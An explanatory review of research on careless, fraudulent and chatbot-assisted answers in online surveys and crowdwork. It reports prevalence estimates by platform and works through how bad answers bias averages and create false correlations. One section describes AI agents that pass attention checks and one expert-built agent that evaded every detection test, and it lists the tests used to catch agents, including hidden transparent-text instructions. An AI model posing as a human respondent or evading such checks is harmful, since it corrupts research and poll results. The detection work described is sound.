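Low pay may contribute to careless answers, but the evidence is thin and doesn't show that paying more would fix a bad sample. Brühlmann and colleagues paid $0.60 for a survey that took nearly 17 minutes on average, or a little over $2 an hour, and paid everyone regardless of quality. Their high flag rates are consistent with low pay causing carelessness, but FigureEight's workers may have been careless whatever they were paid. Douglas and colleagues cite one experiment in which better pay produced better data, and an early MTurk study in which personality scales had normal internal consistency even when workers earned a cent. In Esch and colleagues' data, people who took part for money were slightly more attentive than those who earned rewards inside an app.

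In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (2024), Cuskley and Sulik cite evidence that people speed up, write less and grow more careless towards the end of a long questionnaire. Jones and colleagues found no relationship between a study's length and its flag rate, but the two results are compatible. Only 16 of the pooled studies reported their length, and they lasted between 5 and 32 minutes, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect that appears after half an hour. A study with checks only in its first pages would also miss carelessness that develops later. People who rate chatbot replies for hours are well outside the range that Jones and colleagues could examine.

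Response quality varied greatly by year on MTurk but changed little on Prolific. In January 2021, Esch and colleagues' MTurk workers were among their best respondents. Almost all of them passed at least two of three checks, and alpha for the questionnaire on enjoying thinking was 0.93. Three years later, alpha was 0.07 on MTurk, while on Prolific it had risen slightly, from 0.87 to 0.89. The questionnaire was the same in both years, so a harsher test cannot explain the drop on MTurk.

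Jones and colleagues found no trend by year, but their search ended in 2021, before this collapse. Quality on MTurk had also dropped earlier, so any figure for the platform needs the date the data were collected. Researchers reported a sharp drop in summer 2018, and Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) describe Arechar and Rand's finding that an influx of new workers in March 2020 made samples less attentive, though more like the American public.

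### The claim that 97% of an MTurk sample was worthless

*Too Good to Be True* (Webb and Tangney, 2022) gives the most pessimistic estimate. It describes a doctoral student's first online study, a mental-health questionnaire on MTurk, and concludes that "at best" only 2.6% of the sample was valid. Webb and Tangney blamed bots for much of the invalid data, and many readers took the 2.6% figure to apply to the whole platform.

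Cuskley and Sulik went through the exclusions that reduced 529 people to 14:

1. 193 people were not eligible for the study.
2. 136 failed a quiz about the consent form.
3. 44 abandoned the survey, and another 16 clicked straight through to payment.
4. 16 failed attention checks.
5. 47 failed a test based on response time.
6. Webb and Tangney rejected most of the rest because their answers to two open-ended questions seemed unusual, contradictory, nonsensical or too much like other people's.

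Cuskley and Sulik object that people who were ineligible, failed the consent quiz or gave up had never taken part. They are right, and leaving these people out changes the result a good deal. The sample falls to 156 people, and the 14 who remain after every exclusion are 9% of it. Of the 156, 21% clicked through to payment or failed an attention check. Adding the response-time failures brings the total excluded to 51%, and only the last step takes it above 90%.

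Both of the later steps are open to dispute. Someone with a long completion time may have opened the survey, done something else and then answered properly. In the open questions, Webb and Tangney asked for at least 20 sentences in total and treated repeated statements as suspicious. Cuskley and Sulik reply that many people in their early twenties would be expected to write sentences such as "I will get married". They suspect that some of the odder answers came from people who were bored or annoyed. They estimate that the survey paid about $6 for up to 50 minutes, when 20 minutes is a reasonable maximum for an online study. Webb and Tangney also did not filter participants by location, so some may have struggled with the English. *Too Anecdotal to Be True*, another reply in the same journal, similarly criticizes the study's design.

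Cuskley and Sulik compare the attention-check failures, about 10% of those who remained, with in-person studies in which 14% to 18% of motivated or supervised people failed such checks. For unfiltered MTurk, they instead estimate that about 60% of workers provide acceptable data. They take this figure from Hauser et al.'s *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (2022), which reports that CloudResearch had assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them, or 39%. CloudResearch earns money by screening out the workers it blocks, so its classification is not neutral, but it rests on far more workers than Webb and Tangney's estimate does.

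Cuskley and Sulik made the stronger case about method, and they cite several studies that found no large population of bots on MTurk. They were less convincing when they argued that a yield as low as Webb and Tangney's was off by more than an order of magnitude. Esch and colleagues, who had no stake in the dispute, used a published scale with a fixed cutoff and counted only people who finished. In February 2024, they still found that just 5% of their MTurk sample passed. That was one sample of 429 people on one day, and another might have looked better. But it means that by then researchers could get a nearly worthless batch of MTurk data even when they calculated the yield properly.

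### Organised survey-taking from abroad

Bad answers that look mechanical may not come from bots. After the 2018 scare, Moss and Litman's *After the Bot Scare* reported that workers with suspicious locations were using server farms, which disguised where they were. When Moss and Litman blocked those workers, they collected good data from the rest.

Jaffe et al. (2026) later tried to find out who the workers were. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they ran a series of studies between 2018 and 2023 on MTurk respondents with a record of bad data. They showed them pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called a brinjal in India. The respondents gave the Indian name in 96% of cases. They also said yes more often than no, and they guessed a lower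 height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, a well-known human bias.

The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little or no English. The team also found social networks where members traded advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale. An account registered in the United States is valuable to someone abroad because many studies admit only Americans.

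Litman, one of the researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against this problem. That is a reason for caution about how large the problem is, but the picture test and the interviews are hard to explain any other way. Douglas and colleagues, who had no such interest, found that 47% of their direct MTurk sample shared a location with another respondent, compared with about 10% on Prolific. The main limit of Jaffe et al.'s evidence is that they chose respondents already known to give bad data, so it shows who many of them were but not what share of all careless answers came from abroad.

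Most tests for inattention would also flag people who can't read the question. Shorter tasks, better pay and friendly reminders may help a bored worker, but not one who is guessing because they don't understand the language.

### Students and people in the laboratory

Careless answering long predates crowdwork and is common in student samples. In Douglas and colleagues' comparison, 11% of the students failed to select "strongly agree" when told to, compared with 6% of the MTurk sample and 2% of the Prolific sample. Some of these students may just have left the survey unfinished, as 18% of those who started it did. But the students also recalled the video less well than the Prolific sample and answered a repeated question about green energy less consistently, though they did better than the MTurk workers on both measures.

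Self-reported carelessness follows a similar order. At the end of their survey, Douglas and colleagues asked respondents whether their data were poor because they had been distracted, had not read the questions or had picked answers at random. About 14% of the Prolific sample, 23% of the students and 46% of the MTurk workers did not vouch for their data. An earlier study they cite also found that MTurk workers reported giving lower-quality responses than campus and community participants did. In Brühlmann and colleagues' sample, 17% said they skipped instructions at least half the time, 13% said they answered in patterns and 11% said they rushed. These behaviours are also familiar from studies run for course credit.

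Part of the difference comes from where people answer. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment by Clifford and Jerit (2014) in which 21% of people who took a survey in their ordinary surroundings reported using their phones during it, compared with 9% in a laboratory. In the same experiment, 21% of people in their ordinary surroundings reported talking to someone else, compared with 2% in the laboratory. Supervision reduces these distractions but does not eliminate them. Cuskley and Sulik cite attention-check failure rates of up to 28% among unmotivated people tested in person.

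Self-reports are a weak basis for comparing groups because they depend on the honesty of the people being checked. In Esch and colleagues' 2024 survey, 89% of the MTurk workers said the researchers should use their data.

### Defensible ranges

A reasonable estimate for a curated platform such as Prolific is 2% to 10% of respondents. Esch and colleagues' 2.8% is near the bottom of that range and may be too low, because it counts only respondents who were flagged. Justin Sulik, who does not sell a filter, told the Association for Psychological Science that 5% to 10% of online data are likely to be junk, depending on the platform. Douglas and colleagues' 32% is too high for this purpose, because respondents could fall short for reasons unrelated to attention. The rate in filtered MTurk samples was probably between 2% and 10% or slightly higher.

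For open marketplaces and survey panels with lighter screening, 10% to 30% is a more realistic estimate. In 2024, the rates were 9% on Qualtrics and 14% on Pollfish, after any cleaning by the companies. In 2021, a fifth to a quarter of Qualtrics respondents failed at least two of three checks. On FigureEight, 13% failed both checks and 35% failed at least one. Individual samples can have much higher rates, as Rodriguez et al. found.

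The estimate for unfiltered MTurk depends on the period. Jones and colleagues' average of 10.9% for MTurk studies is a fair guide to what researchers flagged up to 2021, though many used only one or two checks. For the platform's last years, 40% is a sensible lower bound, supported by CloudResearch's blocklist and by how few of Douglas and colleagues' workers could recall the video. The upper end is above 90%, based on a single sample. MTurk has since closed, so that range applies only to data already collected.

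## How common AI-assisted and automated answers are

The tests behind those ranges miss most answers that come from a chatbot, so researchers have tried to measure AI use separately. Their estimates vary as widely as the estimates of carelessness, from 1% of submissions to more than 80% of workers, partly because the studies measure different behaviour.

With AI assistance, a person still takes the survey, whereas AI agents and the older scripted bots fill it in by themselves. Scripted bots follow fixed rules or pick options at random, so their answers are seldom consistent with each other. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two uses of agents. A person can give an agent a link to a single survey, or the agent can hold its own account on a platform, find surveys and get paid with no human involved. The second use is much harder because platforms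 check identities and follow each account across many surveys.

People who run several accounts by hand can also be mistaken for bots. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimates that 33% to 56% of the accounts in two MTurk studies were "puppets" run this way.

### Writing tasks and open questions

The first widely noticed estimate came from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 MTurk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed and on summaries written by ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. It rated 46% as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 33% as almost certainly synthetic. With so few summaries, the true share could have been from about 20% to 61%. Keystroke records gave the classifier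 some support, because it labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

The same team, joined by researchers from Prolific and Microsoft, repeated the task on Prolific that July. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they estimate that about a third of 168 workers used a language model. They then split another 720 workers into nine groups to test countermeasures. Estimated use was 28% among workers who faced no restrictions and 16% among those who were told not to use AI and who either saw the abstract as an image or could not copy and paste. Self-reports were unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in leftovers from the ChatGPT website said they had used it.

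The researchers deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these estimates don't describe crowdwork in general. Ordinary surveys with a few open questions have produced lower rates on Prolific. For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026), Asher, Gold and colleagues recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. They flagged anyone who pasted text or typed too few characters to have produced the answer, then compared the keystrokes with the answer by hand. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, even though the researchers had tried to deter AI use.

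Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a similar rate on Prolific and a far higher one on MTurk. In the summer of 2025 they gave a five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk, all with approval rates above 98%. They flagged participants who had copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who had pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk.

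The Prolific figure represents four flagged people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm who had used a chatbot. Their rules would flag someone who wrote answers in a word processor and miss someone who retyped a chatbot's reply. Such mistakes can't explain the large gap between the platforms, but the 41 participants flagged on MTurk may have been fewer than 41 different people. About 41% of the MTurk sample had closely related internet addresses, compared with nobody on Prolific.

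Looser criteria give higher figures. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That figure is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy a phrase to look it up or move a sentence of their own.

### Evidence from donated chat histories

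All these studies infer AI use from traces in the answers or the typing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They asked Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to donate their chat histories, and later their records of completed studies, then matched the two by time. The final dataset covered 408 workers and 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026.

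Workers sent ChatGPT a message during 1.76% of those submissions. Many of the messages had nothing to do with the study, so the researchers used a language model to label each exchange by whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. The model's labels matched a human reader's in 88 of the 100 submissions checked. By this measure, 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, were AI-assisted. The rate did not rise detectably over the three years.

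Yet 68% of the same workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once. Both figures can be true because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions, and a single assisted one was enough to be counted in the 68%. A worker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using ChatGPT on each submission would have about an 83% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰) of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions.

Use was also uneven. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions, or about 217 each. The other 387 workers averaged between six and seven each. Leaving out the 21 heaviest users lowers the overall rate from 1.00% to 0.40%.

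*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants from an online platform had used a language model to help with open questions. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) identifies the platform as Prolific and reports that fewer than 10% of participants used one very frequently. Asking whether someone has ever used AI therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the data is affected.

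Self-reports are unreliable even as a measure of who has ever used AI. Sehgal and colleagues separately surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help complete a study. The rest took part in a list experiment, which asks people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference between the average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. This gave 14%, not significantly more than the direct question. But about 63% of Prolific workers in a follow-up survey used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as the donated histories suggest, at least 43% of all workers had. Because the list's anonymity made so little difference, many workers had probably forgotten a brief use or did not think it counted as help.

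About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other answers from a fixed set, the format of a preference label. About 55% involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other subjective answers. Workers used ChatGPT more often in longer and better-paid studies. Comparing two long chatbot replies takes longer than ticking a box, so the rate of AI assistance for preference labels could well be higher than 1%.

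Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions that came up for payment and whose instructions, as visible in the chat, explicitly prohibited AI. Workers had little financial reason to stop using AI, and platform safeguards did little to change that.

The 1% estimate could be too high or too low. Sehgal and colleagues studied regular ChatGPT users, who presumably get more help from it than other workers do. But they saw only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the donors also used another chatbot more than once a month. If those other chatbots had provided twice as much help as ChatGPT, the total would still be only 3%. The effect of relying on volunteers is harder to predict, since heavy users may have been less willing to share their chat histories. It is somewhat reassuring that, at the second stage,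 workers who agreed to share their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who declined. The researchers also could not see whether workers submitted what ChatGPT had written.

The best available estimate of AI use in routine research on Prolific is 1%. This is compatible with the 8% or 9% found in surveys with open questions, because many of the 127,000 studies in the donated records must have given workers little reason to consult a chatbot. None of these figures shows how common AI use is on less selective platforms.

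### AI agents and scripted bots

Far fewer respondents seem to be fully automated. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and assessed them with a technical check of their software environment and six behavioural indicators. The technical check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

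Even the MTurk cases were probably not modern AI agents. The flagged respondents answered inconsistently and understood the material poorly, whereas three chatbots that Gordon and colleagues gave the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. The team concluded that the flagged respondents were more like the scripted bots that have long troubled online surveys. They also found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI assistance.

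Prolific has a commercial interest in these results. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company funded the study and built the detection tool. Gordon and one other author work there, and a third used to advise it. The remaining authors said the company had not paid them. In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Outsiders cannot repeat the trial because Prolific has not released the tool.

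Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) are based at universities and published their data and materials, which makes *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* an important comparison. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Some tests were useless, either because they caught hardly any agents or because more than 16% of the people failed them. If that many people fail a test, a high failure rate online would have been little evidence of AI use.

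They kept five tests that nearly all the people passed and many of the agents failed. One flags typing that is too fast, too even or too sparse for a person. Another, called a reverse shibboleth, checks for knowledge that an AI has but an ordinary person lacks. Two hide an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. The last is reCAPTCHA, a common website test for automated visitors. Only 2.4% of the people in the room failed at least one test, compared with 6% to 41% of respondents on seven online platforms.

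The last column of the table applies the correction formula for flag rates, assuming that the tests caught every agent and that people online failed them by accident as often as people tested in person did.

| Platform | Respondents | Failed at least one test | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% | 8.6% |
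| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The corrected range is about 4% to 40%, but it may include people as well as AI agents. Zhang and colleagues point out that online participants may have looked up answers or pasted text, which in-person participants could not easily do with a research assistant present. Prolific's 6% also did not differ significantly from the rate among verified humans. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) therefore go too far when they say, in their commentary on the study, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, that it confirmed a significant penetration of AI bots on all the platforms.

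This ambiguity may explain much of the disagreement with Gordon and colleagues. Their main check is designed to detect automated software, so it should not flag a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer, but a typing test can. If so, many of those who failed on platforms such as Qualtrics were people pasting in answers. But the samples were small, and neither study can rule out that Prolific's tool missed some agents.

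Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are more exposed than any of these platforms because nobody has screened the respondents. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey launched in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 people to answer, and they received 32 responses in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

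### Westwood's warning and the reply

Much of this research responds to a November 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College. The paper called language models a "potential existential threat" to online survey research. Westwood's agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, according to the abstract in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). He argued that survey researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

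Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) describes Westwood's warning that 10 to 52 fake responses, at five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is a lead of 15 people, so 16 extra answers for the other side would reverse it, whoever wrote them. AI matters because it makes such answers cheap to produce and hard to recognize.

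Rothschild and colleagues replied that Westwood had shown what an agent can do but had not measured how often agents do it. They argued that completing one survey does not show that an agent can open an account, pass identity checks, build up a plausible history and avoid the software that looks for coordinated behaviour. They also objected that Westwood had withheld the agent's code, so nobody could test the central claim. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they then posted it online. Gordon, an employee of Prolific, and Rothschild, a former adviser to the company, co-wrote both this reply and the ten-platform study.

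Westwood had declined an invitation to work on the ten-platform study, citing Prolific's financial stake and the secrecy of its detection tool. Each side complained, correctly, that it could not check the other's evidence.

The evidence so far supports Rothschild and colleagues' view of how common agents are. Zhang and colleagues asked six independent experts to build agents that would avoid detection without knowing which tests the survey contained, and the tests detected all of them. A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that they never detected. It took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that people finished in about eight. It also cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1, so anyone using it to earn money would have made a loss.

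This economic protection is weaker than it looks. Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that the cost of running AI agents has been falling rapidly. The cost also deters only people who want the survey fee. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324, which is very little for someone who wants to change the result of a national poll. That person would still need 52 accounts that the platform accepts, so the safety of online polls depends heavily on how well platforms check identities.

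Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, extend Westwood's warning to experiments that measure reaction times in milliseconds, but their evidence is thin. They suspect that bots have reached these experiments because several of 39 Prolific participants had reaction times that resembled simulated data. The three warning signs they looked for did not all appear in the same people, and in a group of that size, a few ordinary participants could easily look odd on one of three measures.

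### Why chatbot answers are not random errors

Workers who consult the same chatbot get similar advice, so their errors lean the same way instead of cancelling out.

The bias is clearest in written answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared language models' answers with those people gave in three studies before ChatGPT's release. The models' answers were more positive and more alike, especially when describing social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, as Zulkey reports, and contained more dehumanizing descriptions of Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. If enough respondents used a chatbot for such questions, a survey would underestimate prejudice.

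One question in Xu and Malkin's survey illustrates the similarity. Participants were asked whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using AI, 16 chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 participants did, and the rest preferred relatives, friends and performers. In the 2023 summarizing task on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues reported a similarity score of 45.6% for the synthetic summaries and 27.1% for the human ones.

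Ten people who consult the same chatbot therefore provide far fewer than ten independent opinions, which weakens the usual remedy, a majority vote. It also undermines checking an AI judge against human labels. If the workers who supplied the labels asked a similar AI, the judge's apparent agreement with people is partly agreement between similar AIs. Veselovsky and colleagues raised this concern in June 2023, when researchers were starting to use crowdworkers to validate the output of language models.

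Chatbot answers can also look better than honest ones. In the summarizing task, synthetic summaries kept 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human summaries. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. An employer who discards the worst work would keep these answers and might discard answers from slower, honest workers.

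Participants who submit well-written answers may still click carelessly through other questions. The participants Asher and colleagues flagged answered questionnaire scales less consistently than the others. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the rest. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, so many of the suspected AI users had probably pasted in text for the open questions and clicked through the others without reading. A developer who asks raters to explain their choices could therefore receive a convincing chatbot-written explanation for a preference that the rater picked carelessly.

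For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much chatbots distort multiple-choice answers. Suspected AI users in the drone survey answered six of nine opinion questions differently from everyone else. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a chatbot had chosen those answers or the participants had clicked on them indiscriminately, but either way the answers leaned in a particular direction.

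Zhang and colleagues found such a shift in answers to a question about whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among respondents who failed the AI tests and 1.04 among those who passed. The MTurk average was 2.33, far above the 0.86 of the people tested in person, but it fell to 1.22 when the researchers removed everyone who had failed. Some of the people removed may sincerely approve of using AI, since they seem to have done it. But a researcher who took the original MTurk average as the view of careful respondents would have greatly overestimated their approval.

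### How much a small share can change a result

Simulations suggest that the damage depends on the study. In one of two cited by Sehgal and colleagues, based on Asher and colleagues' data, an experiment's measured effect fell from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of participants used AI assistance. This is what would happen if the experiment had no effect on the assisted answers, because 90% of 0.40 is 0.36. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so a 10% reduction calls for about 23% more participants, and Asher and colleagues put the increase at up to 30%.

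In the other simulation, by Westwood and Frederick, AI assistance in 4.4% of responses inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points. A group that small could shift a simple percentage that much only if its answers differed from everyone else's by about 52 points. AI assistance can thus make a result look weaker or stronger than it is. Both simulations used a rate of assistance more than four times what Sehgal and colleagues observed. At 1% assistance, the effect in the first example would fall only from 0.40 to 0.396.

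Automated answers can do far more damage when they make up most of a dataset and all take the same side. A 2023 British government public consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses. The health department's bot detection identified 90,835 of them as fraudulent, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all of the fraudulent responses concerned a single question about restricting the sale of disposable vapes, and they opposed the restrictions.

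Among valid respondents, 80% supported the restrictions. If everyone had answered that question, the fraudulent responses would have reduced apparent support to about 19%. No method of averaging or voting could have recovered the public's view from such a large false majority, so the department first had to identify and remove the fraudulent responses.

This was a deliberate campaign, not carelessness. Whoever ran it chose both the question and the answer, much like someone who poisons training data on purpose, and a simple script could have repeated one position 90,000 times. Crowdworkers who consult a chatbot usually have no position to promote and just want to finish the task and get paid.

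## Why careless answers shift averages and create false correlations

Careless answers can lean in one direction because people who stop reading fall into habits, such as clicking the same option repeatedly or agreeing with everything. This shifts averages. When the same people are careless on two measures, the shifts can also make the measures look correlated when they are unrelated.

### What people do when they stop reading

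Few careless people answer at random. Schroeders and colleagues point out that people cannot produce truly random sequences, and repeating one option takes less thought. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, describes a variant called bandlining, in which a person cycles through a few neighbouring options, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", to avoid detection.

Careless people may also favour one side of the scale, though the side differs between surveys. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, found that people who failed attention checks leaned towards the right-hand options, whatever those options meant. Zhang, Domingue and colleagues (2025), in *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, found that careless people leaned left when using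 sliders to answer a questionnaire about height and personal autonomy. Their statistical model separates attentive people from careless ones, whose answers do not depend on the question. It classified about 8% of people as careless, and their answers averaged about 35% of the way along the slider from the left.

The same people answered the questions on five-point scales, where the model put 4.7% of them in the careless group. It estimated that the careless group chose each of the two lowest options a little over a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth if they had chosen all five equally often. These estimates are approximate because the model combines every kind of careless behaviour into one distribution.

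Another habit of careless respondents is to agree with items. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, gave 1,112 Turkish university students a paper questionnaire about sustainable development. One item was an instruction to choose "Neutral". Of the 126 students who chose something else, 122 (97%) chose "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". If they had picked evenly among the four wrong options, only about 63 would have done so. The item could not detect careless students who chose "Neutral" for every item, so the 97% probably doesn't hold for all the careless students.

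### How careless answers move an average

If a share *p* of respondents are careless and their average answer differs from the attentive average by *d* points, the overall average is off by *p* × *d*, however large the sample.

Even random clicking can shift an average. On a scale from 1 to 5, random clicks average 3. They don't change the overall average if attentive people also average 3, but if attentive people average 1.5, a 10% share of random clickers raises the overall average to 1.65.

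Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015) note in *Insufficient Effort Responding* that careless answers as a whole generally center on the midpoint of the scale. The direction of the error therefore depends on how attentive people answer. Careless answers make rare opinions look more common and popular statements less popular.

The careless Turkish students' habit of agreeing distorted the averages most on the six reverse-worded items, where agreement counted as low awareness. Removing these 126 students changed the averages of those items by 0.08 to 0.15 points. Because they made up 11% of the sample, their averages must have differed from everyone else's by about 0.7 to 1.3 points on a five-point scale. For the other 30 items, the same calculation gives a typical difference of about 0.15 points, presumably because attentive students mostly agreed with those statements too.

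The same arithmetic applies when developers ask raters to label something rare. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's replies are harmful and attentive raters always label them correctly. If careless raters supply 10% of the labels and choose between "harmful" and "safe" by coin toss, the reported rate of harm will be 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 50%, or 6.8%. Nearly three-quarters of the "harmful" labels will have come from careless raters, and almost all of those labels will be wrong. Labelling ten times as many replies would make the estimate more precise, but it would still centre on 6.8% rather than 2%.

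### How two shifted averages create a correlation

Suppose two measures are unrelated among attentive people and among careless people, but careless people average *d*₁ higher on the first measure and *d*₂ higher on the second. A person with a high score on the first measure is then more likely than others to be careless, and therefore more likely to have a high score on the second. As a result, the two measures are correlated in the combined sample.

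The size of the effect follows from the covariance, which is the average product of people's distances from the overall averages on the two measures:

1. Set the attentive group's averages to zero. The overall averages are then *pd*₁ and *pd*₂.
2. The attentive group's averages lie *pd*₁ and *pd*₂ below the overall averages. The product of these distances is *p*²*d*₁*d*₂, and the group makes up a share 1 − *p* of the sample.
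3. The careless group's averages lie (1 − *p*)*d*₁ and (1 − *p*)*d*₂ above the overall averages. The product is (1 − *p*)²*d*₁*d*₂, and the group makes up a share *p*.
4. Weight each product by the group's share and add them: (1 − *p*)*p*²*d*₁*d*₂ + *p*(1 − *p*)²*d*₁*d*₂ = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂.

Differences between individuals in the same group add nothing, because the two measures are unrelated within each group. The pooled covariance is therefore

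covariance = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*₁*d*₂.

The correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two measures' standard deviations in the combined sample. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, each measure's variance in the combined sample is 1 + *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², because the gap between the groups adds to the spread.

If 10% of respondents are careless and the difference between their average and that of attentive respondents is 1.5 on both measures, the covariance is 0.10 × 0.90 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.2025. Each variance is 1.2025, so the false correlation is 0.2025 / 1.2025, or about 0.17.

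To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, researchers calculate *t* = *r*√((*n* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)), where *r* is the correlation and *n* is the number of people. They usually call the result significant if *t* is above about 2. With 100 people, a correlation of 0.17 gives a *t* of about 1.7, and most researchers would report no clear relationship. With 500 people, *t* is about 3.8, and a value at least that large would occur in fewer than one in 5,000 studies if the measures were uncorrelated in the sampled population. The calculation is correct, but the correlation comes entirely from mixing careless and attentive people.

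The table gives the false correlation for other shares of careless people, again with differences of 1.5 standard deviations on both measures.

| Share careless | False correlation | Sample size at which it becomes significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | about 2,150 |
| 5% | 0.10 | about 410 |
| 10% | 0.17 | about 140 |
| 20% | 0.26 | about 55 |

A larger sample therefore makes the false correlation more statistically significant instead of removing it. Real correlations also become more significant as the sample grows, so researchers can't use the increase to tell the two apart.

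The false correlation disappears if careless and attentive people have the same average on either measure. It is negative if careless people score higher than attentive people on one measure and lower on the other. Welz, Archimbaud and Alfons (2024), in *How much carelessness is too much?*, derive more general formulas for the bias using robust statistics, the study of how a few bad data points affect an estimate. They point out that earlier work relied on simulations, which cover only the cases their designers chose.

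### A false link between symptoms and learning

Zorowitz and colleagues looked for this effect in studies that relate psychiatric symptoms to task performance. Most people report few symptoms, so careless answers make a healthy person look ill. If that person also does the task carelessly, the study may appear to show that ill people learn badly.

In the summer of 2020, they recruited 208 people from MTurk, through CloudResearch, and 201 from Prolific. They excluded three people with missing data and 20 who said they had taken part on both platforms, which left 386. Participants first answered questionnaires about symptoms and personality, which contained infrequency items such as a claim to have competed in the 1917 Olympics. They then played a 90-round fishing game, choosing one of three beaches in each round. One beach gave a fish 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best beach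 changed every 15 rounds. The session took about ten minutes.

The infrequency items flagged 85 people, or 22% of the sample. Only 26 people, or 7%, played the game no better than chance. The two tests also tended to flag different people. When Zorowitz and colleagues took the most suspicious 10% on each test, only about two in five people on one list were also on the other. One possible reason is that participants could earn a bonus in the game but not on the questionnaires.

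Three of the questionnaires had seven items each and total scores from 0 to 21, so someone who chose each response option equally often would score 10.5. Participants who failed an infrequency item averaged close to that on all three. The table's last column shows the general-population rates that Zorowitz and colleagues used for comparison.

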